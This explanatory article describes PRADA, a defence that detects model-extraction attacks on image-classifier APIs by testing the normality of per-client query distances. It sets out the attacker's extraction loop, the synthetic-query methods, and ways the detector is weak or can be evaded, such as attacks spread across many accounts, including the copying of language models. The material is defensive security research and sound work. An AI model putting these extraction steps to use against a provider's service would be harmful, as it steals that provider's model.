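# Detecting model extraction by testing whether query distances are normally distributed (PRADA)

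## Model extraction and the idea of watching a client's queries

PRADA ("Protecting against DNN model stealing attacks") is a technique for detecting when a client of an online classifier is using the classifier's answers to build a copy of it. A DNN is a deep neural network, the layered kind of model used for most image recognition. The server records each client's inputs, measures how far each new one lies from that client's earlier ones, and raises an alarm when those distances stop following the bell-shaped normal distribution. *PRADA* (Juuti, Szyller and colleagues, 2019) proposed the technique along with new copying attacks, and tested it on classifiers of handwritten digits and traffic signs.

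### Prediction interfaces and why people copy the models behind them

Many companies keep a trained model on their own servers and let customers use it only through a prediction API. The customer's program sends an input, such as a photograph of a road sign, and receives a class label ("speed limit 80 km/h"), often with a confidence value for each possible class. The parameters and training data stay on the server. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the business built on this arrangement, called machine learning as a service, in which users train models or rent ready-made ones on cloud platforms, typically paying per query.

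Each query and its answer form a labelled training example, so an attacker who collects enough of them can train a copy of the model. This is called model extraction. The queried model is the target model, and the copy is the substitute model.

In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) showed that simple models can be copied with very few queries. A logistic regression with $d$ input features returns the confidence $1/(1+e^{-(w\cdot x+\beta)})$, which contains $d+1$ unknown numbers, the $d$ weights in $w$ and the offset $\beta$. Taking the logarithm of the odds for each answer gives one linear equation in those unknowns, so $d+1$ random queries almost always determine the whole model. On Amazon's service, where they attacked models they had trained in their own accounts, they needed 650 queries and 70 seconds to get a digit classifier that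 matched the original on every input they tried.

One motive for copying a model is to avoid paying for queries. Google at the time charged at least $0.50 per 1,000 queries to other people's models. Tramèr and colleagues also point to privacy, since a copy can leak information about the original's training data, and to evasion, since someone with a copy of a model that detects spam, malware or fraud can study in private what it lets through. Juuti and colleagues put most weight on a broader form of evasion that uses adversarial examples, which are inputs with small, deliberate alterations that make a classifier get them wrong. An adversarial example that fools a good copy will often fool the original too.

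Concern about model extraction has since moved to language models. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) cites reports from this year in which Anthropic described copying through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and Google described a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts. It counts PRADA among the defences that flag individual accounts.

### The extraction loop

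Equation-solving works on small models. The networks in the PRADA experiments were about 250 times bigger than the ones Tramèr and colleagues had attacked, and to copy a network of that size the attacker has to learn from examples, in rounds. The general loop, as Juuti and colleagues set it out, goes like this:

1. The attacker collects seed samples, a few natural inputs to start from, and sends them to the target for labels. In these experiments that meant about ten images per class.
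2. The attacker picks an architecture and training settings for the substitute, for instance by trying several settings on the seeds and keeping the best.
3. The attacker trains the substitute on the seeds and the target's labels for them.
4. With this rough substitute as a guide, the attacker makes new queries, sends them to the target and adds the answers to the training set.
5. The attacker updates the substitute and goes back to step 4, until the query budget runs out.

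An earlier attack by Papernot and colleagues used roughly 6,400 queries. Juuti and colleagues allowed theirs up to 102,400, which would have cost about $51 at Google's 2016 minimum price.

The attacker in this threat model can send any input of the right format and sees at least the top predicted label. The attacker cannot access the target's parameters or training data and lacks a large set of suitable natural images. The lack of images is an assumption about the attacker's resources, and much of the later analysis depends on it.

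Returning only a label, instead of a full set of confidence values, gives a provider little protection against extraction. Tramèr and colleagues could still match targets on more than 99% of the input space from labels alone, though they needed up to 100 times as many queries. Juuti and colleagues found that, on their networks, withholding confidence values made practically no difference to how well the copy agreed with the original, although adversarial examples transferred less well when the attacker saw only labels. A provider can still examine a client's queries for signs of extraction.

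### Synthetic and natural queries

One way an attacker can get new inputs is to compute synthetic queries, usually from earlier queries. For example, an attacker who has already sent a scan of a handwritten 7 can shift each pixel slightly, in a direction given by the substitute model's gradient, and send the altered image as a new query. This method is called Jacobian augmentation.

A natural query is a real-world input that the attacker sends unmodified. It need not relate to the target's task. For example, the attacker can send a photograph of a beach to the traffic-sign classifier, record the predicted sign, and train the substitute on that label even though it doesn't describe the photograph. Knockoff Nets is the standard attack that uses such images.

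Natural images that fit the task help an attacker much more per query than synthetic ones. In the team's early runs on handwritten digits, 50 seeds followed by 3,150 synthetic queries produced a copy about as good as one made with 200 natural digits alone. The team in effect advised attackers to use as much natural data as possible. Attackers fall back on synthetic queries when natural data is scarce, and PRADA's design assumes an attacker in that position.

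### The two test models

The original experiments use two target models, each trained on its own image dataset. MNIST contains 70,000 greyscale scans of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels, in 10 classes. The MNIST target was a four-layer network with about 500,000 parameters. Juuti and colleagues trained it on 55,000 of the images, and it classified about 98% of test images correctly.

GTSRB, the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, has 43 classes of road sign. The photographs range from 15 by 15 to 215 by 215 pixels, and the team resized them all to 32 by 32. The target model for this dataset had five layers, about 700,000 parameters and an accuracy of about 95%. The dataset has several problems that the digit scans don't. Some signs are far more common than others, many pictures share a dark exposure or a green background whatever sign they show, and the images come in runs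 of the same physical sign at different distances.

Both networks were small even in 2019 and are tiny compared with the models companies sell access to today. The results are therefore evidence about small image classifiers, and they don't establish how far they apply to larger models.

### Measuring how good a copy is

Tramèr and colleagues write the target as $f$, the copy as $\hat f$, and define the test error over a held-out set $D$ as the share of inputs on which the two disagree:

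$$R_{\text{test}}(f,\hat f)=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D} d\big(f(x),\hat f(x)\big),$$

where $d$ is 0 if the two labels match and 1 if they don't. They pair it with a uniform error, which is the same sum over inputs drawn at random from the whole input space. For images the two can come far apart, because nearly all random inputs are noise. The true label $y$ plays no part in the formula. A substitute that reproduces the target's mistakes scores better than one that corrects them.

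The PRADA experiments use a variant called test agreement. For each class $c$, let $P_c$ be the share of the images the substitute puts in $c$ that the target also puts there, and let $R_c$ be the share of the images the target puts in $c$ that the substitute also puts there. The F-score for the class is $F_c = 2P_cR_c/(P_c+R_c)$. Test agreement is the macro-average of $F_c$, so every class gets the same weight, however few images it has. On GTSRB, a copy therefore can't score well just by learning the common signs.

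By this measure, the best attack in the paper reached 97.9% on MNIST and 62.5% on GTSRB. The attack by Papernot and colleagues reached 95.1% and 16.9%, and one based on the random queries of Tramèr and colleagues stayed below 7% and 1%. The 62.5% slightly understates the best attack's success on GTSRB, since its top-5 agreement, which also accepts near misses, was 92%.

A copy that agrees poorly with the target model can still help an attacker. On GTSRB, 41.1% of the adversarial examples made with the copy that had only 16.9% agreement, each aimed at a particular wrong class, transferred to the target. A provider worried about attacks on the model's reliability therefore has reason to want extraction detected early, before the copy becomes accurate.

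### Why one query gives so little away

A person would still read the altered 7 as a 7, the target model would probably classify it as one, and an honest customer with a bad scanner could have sent something like it. The beach photograph is an ordinary photograph, odd only because of the model it was sent to. One label teaches the attacker almost nothing. The harm comes from thousands of labels together, which a rule that checks one input at a time cannot detect.

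Such rules did exist in 2018, mostly as detectors of adversarial examples. Some retrain the model on altered inputs, some randomise its decisions, and others check whether an input looks like the training data. Juuti and colleagues had two complaints about them. These methods take it for granted that honest clients send inputs distributed like the training set, so a customer with genuine but different-looking pictures may set them off. And extraction queries don't have to look adversarial. Random inputs don't, and in 2018 the team tried a variant that moved each image towards the middle of its own class, the opposite of what an adversarial example does. (It copied badly, so it matters more as a counterexample than as a threat.)

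The second complaint seems more serious. A provider could reduce false alarms by recalibrating a filter on its real traffic, but recalibration won't make a filter for adversarial inputs respond to queries that aren't adversarial.

PRADA examines how a client's queries relate to each other. The PRADA paper reports that the known attacks all had the same two phases. The attacker first sends natural or random inputs, which give the substitute model a rough idea of where the classes meet, and then sends synthetic inputs that resemble earlier ones to refine those boundaries. These synthetic queries cluster in a few areas of the input space, which changes the distribution of distances between queries. PRADA assumes that an honest client keeps drawing inputs from much the same source, so the distribution keeps its shape.

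PRADA compares each client's queries only with that client's own earlier queries. The defender needs no description of the training data and no access to the inside of the model, only a sensible way to measure the distance between two inputs, which for images was ordinary Euclidean distance. The server does have to store queries for every client, which the team estimated would take between 1 and 30 megabytes per client. Because the method examines each client separately, it was not designed to detect a single attack spread over many accounts, as the authors acknowledged.

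The same reasoning has since been applied to language models. Because extraction takes many queries, *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) tests whether a whole window of traffic has shifted in meaning, even though each query looks plausible. The window may include queries from several users, whereas PRADA follows one client at a time.

### What the authors claimed, and when

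Mika Juuti, Sebastian Szyller, Samuel Marchal and N. Asokan, a security group at Aalto University in Finland, first posted the work in May 2018 and presented it at the IEEE European Symposium on Security and Privacy (EuroS&P) in Stockholm on 19 June 2019. The 2018 version counted how many sufficiently different queries a client had sent and raised an alarm when the count's growth rate changed abruptly. By 2019 the team had replaced this rule with a statistical test of whether the distances between queries are normally distributed. In later work, "PRADA" nearly always means this second version.

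Juuti and colleagues called PRADA "the first step towards generic and effective detection of DNN model extraction attacks" and reported that it caught every earlier extraction attack with no false positives. The claim to be first depends on the word "generic", because others had already proposed recording clients' requests and estimating how much of the input space they covered or how closely they clustered around the class boundaries. Those monitors were built for decision trees, and Juuti and colleagues argued that they would not carry over to deep networks. The claim about earlier attacks rests on tests of two published ones, from Tramèr and colleagues and from Papernot and colleagues, both of which depend on synthetic queries. In their Stockholm talk, they still listed robust detection as an open problem.

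## How queries become a set of minimum distances

In the final version of PRADA, the server reduces all of a client's queries to one list of numbers, which Juuti and colleagues call $D$. Each number is a minimum distance, the distance from a new query to the nearest earlier query that the server compared it with. The normality test uses only this list, so PRADA can't detect a pattern in a client's queries that doesn't affect $D$.

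### From a query to a distance

For each client, the server keeps one growing set $G_c$ per class. It holds earlier queries that the target model put in class $c$, and beside each one the server notes the minimum distance that the query had when it arrived. Each class also has a threshold $T_c$, which decides whether a new query enters the set. When a query $x$ comes in, the procedure runs as follows:

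1. The target model classifies $x$, as it would have done anyway. Call the predicted class $c$.
2. If this is the client's first query in class $c$, the server stores it, notes a distance of 0 beside it and sets $T_c$ to 0. It adds nothing to $D$.
3. Otherwise the server measures the distance from $x$ to every query in $G_c$ and keeps the smallest:
$$d_{\min}(x)=\min_{y\in G_c}\operatorname{dist}(x,y).$$
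4. The server adds $d_{\min}(x)$ to $D$, whether it is large or small.
5. If $d_{\min}(x)$ is greater than $T_c$, the server stores $x$ in $G_c$ with its distance and updates the threshold:
$$T_c\leftarrow\max\big(T_c,\ \text{mean}-\text{standard deviation}\big),$$
where the mean and standard deviation are those of the distances noted in $G_c$. If $d_{\min}(x)$ is not greater than $T_c$, the server discards $x$ and leaves the threshold alone.

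Because of the maximum in the last step, $T_c$ can rise but never fall.

### A worked example

Suppose the inputs are single numbers instead of images, and the target puts all of them in the same class. The client sends 0, 10, 4, 4.5 and 25, in that order. This example uses the population standard deviation, which divides by the number of values.

| Query | Nearest stored query | Added to $D$ | Stored? | $T$ afterwards |
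|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | nothing | yes | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | yes | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 4 | yes | 0.56 |
| 4.5 | 4 | 0.5 | no | 0.56 |
| 25 | 10 | 15 | yes | 1.53 |

After the second query, the noted distances are 0 and 10. Their mean and standard deviation are both 5, so $T$ stays at 0. The third query makes the noted distances 0, 10 and 4, with mean 4.67 and standard deviation 4.11, so $T$ rises to 0.56. The query 4.5 is 0.5 from the stored 4, which is below $T$, so the server adds the distance to $D$ but does not add the query to the growing set. At the end, $D$ contains 10, 4, 0.5 and 15, and the growing set contains 0, 10, 4 and 25.

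If the client sends 12, its nearest stored neighbour is 10, so the server adds 2 to $D$ and stores the query. $D$ then contains 0, 10, 4, 15 and 2, whose mean minus standard deviation is 0.67. Without the maximum, $T$ would drop from 1.53 to 0.67. Such drops are likely because new queries tend to land closer to old ones as the set fills up.

If the server had used the sample standard deviation, which divides by one less than the number of values, $T$ would still have been 0 when 4.5 arrived, and the server would have stored it. The difference between the two formulas matters here because there are so few queries, and it becomes negligible once a class holds hundreds.

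Discarding close queries saves memory and time and loses little accuracy. If the client sends 4.5 a second time, the server no longer has the first 4.5, so it adds 0.5 to $D$ where the true distance is 0. Every discarded query lies within $T$ of some stored query, and the server never deletes stored queries. By the triangle inequality, a recorded distance therefore exceeds the true one by at most the current $T$.

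In the 2018 version, the growing set triggered the alarm. It now serves only as the reference against which the server measures new queries. A run of near-duplicates adds almost nothing to this set, but each one still adds a small distance to $D$.

### One list for all classes

Each class has its own growing set and threshold, but all the distances go into the same $D$. If the target had put 25 in a different class from the other four inputs, 25 would have been the first query in its class, and $D$ would have ended as 10, 4, 0.5. If the client then sent 26 and the target put it in the same class as 25, the server would add a distance of 1 to $D$ without recording which class it came from.

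Pooling distances from all classes gives the test enough data sooner. The traffic-sign model has 43 classes, so 100 queries spread evenly would leave each class with only one or two distances. The drawback is that some classes have more similar members than others, and $D$ mixes distances from all of them.

The server uses the target model's predicted class to choose which growing set to compare a query with, since it doesn't know the true class. A misclassified image is compared with the wrong set, but that should be rare for ordinary inputs because both target models were accurate. A beach photograph sent to the sign model has no true class, so the server compares it with whatever it has stored under the predicted sign. The 2018 version of the PRADA paper notes that this helps the defender, because a client doesn't know how the target will label a new input before sending it and so can't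 be sure which stored queries the server will compare it with.

The minimum distance changes quickly when a client switches from natural to synthetic queries. The 2018 PRADA experiments included running the attack by Papernot and colleagues against the digit model. The distances dropped clearly in every class after the fifth query, when the attacker ran out of natural images and began computing synthetic ones.

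### Which distance to use

For images, Juuti and colleagues used the Euclidean distance between pixel values. If two images each consist of $n$ values, it is

$$\operatorname{dist}(x,y)=\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-y_i)^2}.$$

L2 distance is easy to compute and requires no trained model, but it doesn't closely match human judgments of similarity. In a digit scan with 784 pixels, where 0 is black and 1 is white, turning nine black pixels white moves the image a distance of 3. Changing every pixel by 0.11 is much harder to see, but moves it 3.08. Two dark photographs of different road signs can also be closer together than a dark and a bright photograph of the same sign.

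Building $D$ this way helps detect Jacobian augmentation, which moves each pixel up or down by the same fixed step. A new digit image therefore lies at most $\sqrt{784}=28$ times the step size from the image it came from, and usually not much less, so a long series of such queries tends to fill $D$ with similar distances.

According to the PRADA paper, the distance measure is the only part of the method that has to change with the type of data. For images, the paper also mentions other norms and structural similarity, which compares local patterns of light and contrast. For audio, it suggests a decibel measure of how loud the difference between two recordings is. For malware, it suggests the $L^1$ norm, the sum of the absolute differences. If programs are described by yes-or-no features, this is the number of features on which two programs differ. The experiments covered only images, so a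 provider who adopted one of these other measures would have to check again that honest clients' distances look normal.

Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019) argue in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* that pixel distance is too easy to evade, because slightly rotating or shifting an image can change the distance dramatically. Their detector, which looks for clients constructing adversarial examples, encodes each image with a neural network trained to give similar-looking images similar codes, then measures the distance between the codes. This is more complicated than PRADA's approach because the network has to be trained.

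### Memory

Juuti and colleagues estimated storage from the number of queries that enter the growing sets. For 6,000 benign queries drawn from the MNIST test images, the server kept 3,374, averaging 561 bytes each, for a total of 1.9 MB. For 6,000 traffic-sign photographs, it kept 3,025 at 9.3 kB each, or 28.1 MB. Storing queries from a second collection, of Belgian traffic signs, took 30.2 MB.

Between 44% and 50% of the queries in these three cases were therefore too close to a stored query to be kept. A threshold one standard deviation below the mean of normally distributed distances would exclude only about 16%. Part of the gap probably arises because $T$ is calculated only from the distances of stored queries. Those distances had already passed the threshold, so small ones never lower the average and $T$ tends to rise.

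The server needs less memory for an attacker than for an honest client because the stored set stops growing after an alarm. When the server detected the two Jacobian-based attacks on the digit model, it had stored 98 images on average, or about 55 kB. For the traffic-sign model, the average was 343 images, or 3.2 MB.

The storage estimate for the digits looks low. An uncompressed 28 by 28 pixel scan takes 784 bytes at one byte per pixel, so the average of 561 must refer to compressed files. To compute distances quickly, a server would keep the images decompressed. Stored as 32-bit numbers, the 3,374 digits would take about 10.6 MB, which is more than five times the estimate but still small for one client.

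The number of clients matters more. Juuti and colleagues estimated that a service with a few hundred simultaneous clients would need a few gigabytes, which they considered reasonable for a cloud server. At 30 MB per client, 100,000 clients would need 3 terabytes, and the total would keep rising because the algorithm never removes anything from a growing set. Several later papers criticise PRADA's memory use. *FDINet* (2023) objects to the memory that past queries take up, and proposes a detector that compares each query with a fixed set of training images instead. *HODA* (2021) describes a detector based on how hard a client's queries are to classify, which stores as few as five integers per client. In its test on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, PRADA stored 471 images for a client who had sent 500.

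Storing the queries also creates a privacy problem, as Chen and colleagues noted, because a customer's images stay on the server longer than classification requires. Their detector keeps each user's queries only for a limited time.

### Running time

For each query, the server computes the distance to every stored query in the predicted class. With $|G_c|$ stored queries of $n$ pixel values each, the work is proportional to $|G_c|\times n$, so queries take longer to process as the growing set gets larger. If the server stores a constant share of queries, the total time for a client rises with the square of the number of queries the client sends.

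Hanzlik, Salem and colleagues (2018) were the first to measure the time per query, in *MLCapsule*, a system that lets a provider run its model on the customer's own computer, inside a protected area of memory called an enclave. They added the first version of PRADA, which compared queries with a growing set in much the same way, and timed it with 3,000 stored images, roughly the number stored after 5,000 benign queries.

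| Images | Values per image | Normal memory | Inside the enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 2.6 ms | 35 ms |
| CIFAR | 3,072 | 10.1 ms | 38 ms |
| Traffic signs | 138,675 | 440 ms | 2,200 ms |

In normal memory, the time is almost exactly proportional to image size, as the formula predicts. The traffic-sign figure makes PRADA look slower than it was in the original experiments, because Hanzlik and colleagues used signs at 215 by 215 pixels, while the PRADA team had resized theirs to 32 by 32, the same size as the CIFAR images. Hanzlik and colleagues also describe measuring the distance to all the stored images. PRADA only has to compare a query with those in its predicted class, which would cut the work to about a tenth for ten equally common classes.

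In a much larger test, *ES Attack* (Yuan, Ding and colleagues, 2020) took about 33 hours to run PRADA on 300,000 synthetic queries to a digit classifier. PRADA processed 2.46 images per second on average, and its response time rose as images accumulated. It also failed to flag the queries, and the paper concluded that it was impractical for a commercial service. The full attack uses around 120 million queries on this dataset, which would take a year and a half to check even at a steady 2.46 images per second.

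The growing set alone probably doesn't explain the 33 hours. At the speed Hanzlik and colleagues measured for digits in normal memory, 300,000 queries would take about 11 hours even if the server stored every query and compared each new one with all of them. Comparing each query only with those in its own class, one of ten, would cut that to about one hour. The remaining time could come from slower code or hardware, or from the normality test, which the server repeats for each new query on a list $D$ that also grows.

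*HODA* gives an average running time of 0.470 seconds for PRADA on CIFAR-10 at 500 queries, compared with 0.001 seconds for its own method. It doesn't specify whether these times are per query or for the whole sequence. If they are for the sequence, PRADA took about a millisecond per query, which no customer would notice. If they are per query, PRADA took about as long at 500 queries as it did on average in the 300,000-query test, which seems hard to reconcile with a running time that rises with the number of stored images.

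The delay is therefore likely to be modest for a client who sends a few thousand small images. It becomes a serious problem with large images or very long query histories, and the heaviest users have the longest histories, whether or not they are honest. A provider could spare customers the wait by returning each answer immediately and computing the distances afterwards, but the server would still do the same computation, and an attacker would receive more answers before an alarm.

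## How the normality test raises an alarm

Once a client has sent enough queries, the server computes the Shapiro-Wilk statistic $W$, which measures how closely the distances in $D$ follow a normal distribution. The server raises an alarm when $W$ falls below the detection threshold $\delta$.

### From the list to an alarm

The server runs these steps after every query, once it has updated $D$:

1. If $D$ holds 100 distances or fewer, the server stops here and waits for the next query.
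2. Otherwise it calculates the mean and standard deviation of $D$ and makes a trimmed copy, $D'$, that leaves out every value more than three standard deviations from the mean.
3. It computes $W$ on $D'$.
4. If $W<\delta$, it raises an alarm. If not, it returns to step 1 at the next query.

The trimming doesn't alter $D$, so every test starts from the client's whole history. Because the first query in each class adds no distance, the earliest possible alarm comes at the 102nd query. It comes at the 111th if the client's queries reach all ten digit classes, and at the 144th if they reach all 43 sign classes. PRADA therefore can't protect very simple models. For example, 51 queries are almost always enough to extract a logistic regression with 50 features, so an attacker could finish before the first test.

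Juuti and colleagues suggest that the provider choose $\delta$ after a training period in which the service receives only benign traffic, setting it to the highest value that causes no false alarm. A higher $\delta$ makes the detector more likely to catch attacks, but also more likely to flag honest clients with unusual habits. The right value depends on what customers use the model for.

After an alarm the provider can block the client, but an attacker with other accounts can continue. Juuti and colleagues also suggest answering with the second or third most likely class, so that the attacker trains the substitute model on wrong labels. In 2018 they expected this to degrade the copy without the attacker noticing, but in the later version they say only that it may plausibly work. It would also make a false alarm more harmful, since an honest customer would get wrong answers without warning.

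### The formula for W

Shapiro and Wilk (1965) introduced the statistic in *An analysis of variance test for normality*. For $n$ values it is

$$W=\frac{\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{n}a_i\,x_{(i)}\Big)^2}{\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-\bar x)^2}.$$

Here $x_{(i)}$ is the $i$-th smallest distance and $\bar x$ is the mean. The denominator measures the spread of the distances, whatever their distribution, by adding up their squared deviations from the mean. The numerator also measures spread, but uses a weighted sum of the sorted distances, with the constants $a_i$ as weights. The numerator is close to the denominator if the distances look normally distributed, and smaller if they don't.

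The constants come from a comparison with an ideal normal sample. If someone repeatedly draws five values from a standard normal distribution, the largest will average about 1.16, the second largest about 0.50 and the middle one 0. According to StatsRef, an online statistics reference, the sorted values of a normal sample should lie close to a straight line when plotted against such averages, and a least-squares fit of that line gives the constants. If $m$ is the vector of averages and $V$ the matrix of variances and covariances of the sorted values, then

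$$a^{\top}=\frac{m^{\top}V^{-1}}{\sqrt{m^{\top}V^{-1}V^{-1}m}}.$$

The constants come in pairs of equal size and opposite sign, so the sum in the numerator is one constant times the difference between the largest and smallest values, plus another constant times the difference between the second largest and second smallest, and so on. If $n$ is odd, the median has a constant of 0.

For five values, the two constants are 0.6646 and 0.2413. If the distances are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the weighted sum is $0.6646\times(5-1)+0.2413\times(4-2)=3.141$, and its square is 9.87. The squared deviations from the mean of 3 add up to $4+1+0+1+4=10$, so $W=9.87/10$, or about 0.99.

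For the values 1, 1, 1, 1, 5, the second pair contributes nothing because both of its values are 1. The weighted sum is $0.6646\times 4=2.658$, which squares to 7.07. The mean is 1.8 and the squared deviations add up to 12.8, so $W=7.07/12.8$, or about 0.55. This is the lowest value possible for five numbers, since StatsRef gives the minimum as $na_1^2/(n-1)$, which is 0.552 for $n=5$.

These examples only illustrate the formula, since PRADA never tests so few values. It is also hard to judge a distribution's shape from five values. For example, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 scores 0.99 even though the values are evenly spaced, with no bump in the middle.

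$W$ is more informative for longer lists. Because the constants add up to 0 and their squares add up to 1, $W$ is the squared correlation between the sorted distances and the constants. One hundred evenly spaced values give a $W$ of about 0.955, so even a completely flat distribution can come within 0.05 of the maximum of 1. One hundred values split equally between two distances give about 0.64. Jacobian augmentation moves $D$ towards the two-value pattern because it adds many similar distances to the more varied ones from the seed samples.

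Shapiro and Wilk tabulated their constants only up to $n=50$, which is too few for PRADA. For larger samples, Real Statistics, a website on statistics in Excel, directs readers to a later method by Royston that approximates the constants with a formula.

### Shape without scale

Multiplying every distance by a constant $k$ multiplies both the squared weighted sum and the squared deviations in the denominator by $k^2$, so the factors cancel. The distances 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 give $986.6/1000$, the same 0.99 as before. Adding a constant to every distance also leaves the result unchanged, because both parts of the formula depend only on differences.

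The test gives the same result whether the server records pixel brightness from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 255, because the trimming limits and the class thresholds $T_c$ scale along with the distances. The provider can also use the same $\delta$ for clients who send very similar pictures and clients who send very different ones.

Small distances do not raise an alarm by themselves. If a client's queries all lie unusually close together, but their distances are roughly normally distributed around a small average, $W$ is close to 1. In the attacks that PRADA was built to detect, short distances lower $W$ because they are mixed with the longer distances from the natural queries.

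The order of the distances also has no effect on $W$, because the formula sorts them first. A client who sends 200 varied pictures and then 200 near-copies gets the same $W$ as one who alternates between the two, provided the lists contain the same distances. If all the distances in $D'$ are identical, the numerator and denominator are both 0 and $W$ is undefined, so an implementation needs a separate rule for that case.

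### Why Shapiro-Wilk, and why a fixed cut-off

Juuti and colleagues considered two other normality tests. The Anderson-Darling test compares the share of values below each point with the share that a normal curve predicts, and gives extra weight to the tails. The K-squared test combines skewness (how lopsided the distribution is) and kurtosis (how heavy its tails are). The team chose Shapiro-Wilk because its statistic differed most between benign and attack queries for the attacks and datasets they had. In more general simulations by Razali and Wah (2011), whom the paper cites, Shapiro-Wilk was also the best at recognising non-normal samples, with Anderson-Darling close behind.

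$W$ also suits a fixed threshold better than the other two statistics. For a given non-normal distribution, the Anderson-Darling and K-squared statistics grow roughly in proportion to the number of values, while $W$ settles near one value. A single cut-off on $W$ can therefore mark about the same degree of non-normality at 150 distances as at 5,000.

Analysts usually apply Shapiro-Wilk as a significance test. In *Shapiro-Wilk Test for Normality*, a guide from the US national laboratory PNNL, the null hypothesis is that the data come from a normal distribution. The analyst rejects it if a $W$ as low as the one observed would be rare in normal samples of the same size. The cutoff depends on sample size. At the common 5% level, it is 0.762 for 5 values, 0.905 for 20 and 0.947 for 50 in Shapiro and Wilk's table, and about 0.975 for 100 and 0.997 for 1,000 by Royston's approximation.

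The evenly spaced list shows the effect. With 50 values, $W$ is 0.956 and the p-value is about 0.058, so the test narrowly fails to reject normality. With 100 values, $W$ is almost unchanged at 0.955, but the p-value falls to about 0.002 and the test rejects, because the larger sample gives more evidence that the same shape isn't normal. Image distances are never exactly normal, so a provider using p-values would eventually flag every honest customer who sent enough queries.

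PRADA compares $W$ with $\delta$ directly, so the alarm depends on how far the distances depart from a normal distribution, and a customer doesn't become more suspicious simply by sending many queries.

A p-value would be hard to interpret here anyway. In *The Shapiro-Wilk and Related Tests for Normality*, the null hypothesis is that the values are independent draws from one normal distribution. The distances in $D$ are not independent, because each one depends on which queries the server stored earlier, and they tend to shrink as the growing sets fill up. The server also repeats the test at every query, so it tests a customer who sends 5,000 pictures nearly 4,900 times. With a 5% chance of error in each test, there would almost certainly be at least one false alarm, even though the tests overlap heavily.

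A test at the 5% significance level has an intended false-alarm rate before anyone collects data, but the rate for a fixed cut-off $\delta$ has to be measured on real traffic. $W$ also varies more in short lists, so an honest client's $W$ is more likely to fall below $\delta$ by chance soon after the 100-distance minimum than later on.

### What trimming can hide

A single extreme value can lower $W$ sharply, as the example of 1, 1, 1, 1, 5 shows. Suppose an honest client has 100 distances that follow a normal distribution almost perfectly, with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1, and then sends one unusual picture with a distance of 15. Without trimming, $W$ would drop from nearly 1 to roughly 0.75. The extreme value lies about seven standard deviations from the mean of all 101 distances, so the server leaves it out and $W$ stays high. In a perfectly normal list, the rule removes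 only about 3 values in 1,000.

Trimming also removes the distances an attack produces, as long as there are few of them. Whatever their distribution, at most one in nine distances can lie three or more standard deviations from the mean (Chebyshev's inequality), and a cluster on one side of the mean can lie that far out only if it contains at most one in ten. A larger cluster widens the standard deviation so much that its members fall within three standard deviations. Trimming may therefore delay an alarm at the start of an attack, but it can't hide thousands of synthetic queries that follow a few hundred natural ones.

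Trimming matters even less for the short distances that Jacobian augmentation produces. If the natural queries have a mean distance of 8 and a standard deviation of 3, the lower limit is $-1$. A distance can't be negative, so the server keeps every short distance, however many there are. It discards short distances only when the mean is more than three times the standard deviation, which requires the natural distances to lie close together. Nothing similar keeps long distances within the upper limit, so the rule mostly discards inputs unlike anything the client sent before.

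### The version of May 2018

The rule that the normality test replaced looked for an abrupt change in how fast a client's growing sets grew. To find one, the server compared the two most recent windows of 25 queries. Write $g_1$ for the share of queries stored during the older window and $g_2$ for the share stored during the newer one. The server computed

$$r=\frac{|g_2-g_1|}{\max(g_1,\,g_2,\,0.0001)}$$

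and raised an alarm if $r$ exceeded 0.75. The 0.0001 only prevents division by zero. In all other cases $r$ equals 1 minus the smaller share divided by the larger one, so an alarm meant that one window had added less than a quarter as many queries as the other. The rule reacted to sudden bursts of growth as well as to sudden stops.

Synthetic queries cause a stop because they land near stored ones and mostly fail to enter the growing set. The attacker's switch from natural to synthetic queries came after 50 queries on the digit model and 430 on the traffic-sign model. Juuti and colleagues reported how many queries each attack had made when the alarm went off:

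| Attack | Digits | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|
| Papernot and colleagues | 70 | 449 |
| New attack, steps towards other classes | 71 | 448 |
| New attack, steps towards the image's own class | 71 | 452 |
| Tramèr and colleagues | 3,041 | 1,049 |

The first three rows follow almost directly from the settings. If the growing set grew steadily until the switch and then stopped, the newer window would contain 6 natural and 19 synthetic queries 19 queries after the switch. Then $g_2$ would be $6/25$ of $g_1$ and $r$ would be 0.76, just over the limit. The actual delays were between 18 and 22 queries. The direction of the synthetic steps hardly mattered, because the two new attacks moved images equally far.

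The attack based on Tramèr and colleagues begins with random inputs, so it has no switch from natural to synthetic queries for the rule to detect. The PRADA team wasn't concerned about the slow detection because that attack copies deep networks so slowly. In their 2019 slides, they estimated that it would need far more than 500,000 queries to succeed.

PRADA counted false alarms by simulating 20 honest clients, five for each of four collections of digits or signs. Each client sent 5,000 randomly chosen images. The paper tried window lengths from 5 to 40 and limits on $r$ from 0.1 to 0.8, and kept the pair that gave quick detection and no false alarms on all four collections. It then reported results on the same clients and attacks it had used to choose these settings, so the absence of false alarms is partly a result of the tuning.

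The 2018 description is inconsistent about when detection starts. In the text, it starts after two windows of queries, or 50 queries, but in the pseudocode it starts only once the server has stored more than 50 images. On the digits, the server had stored only 43 images on average when it detected an attack, so the experiments must have followed the text.

### Which PRADA a paper means

The revised text, which introduced the normality test, lists web pages that the team last visited on 14 November 2018, so it was finished on or after that date. The team doesn't explain the change in that text's discussion of the method or in the conference slides, which omit the earlier rule.

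The rule can't have been changed for speed, at least on the digits, because a detector that waits for more than 100 distances can't raise an alarm at query 70. But the new rule has one setting to tune instead of two. It may also have suited the kinds of honest traffic that the team added to its tests. In 2018 the simulated clients picked images at random, while the slides also list clients who send runs of 30 pictures from the traffic-sign sequences. Thirty near-identical photographs would probably stall the growing set for a whole window, which the old rule treated as an attack.

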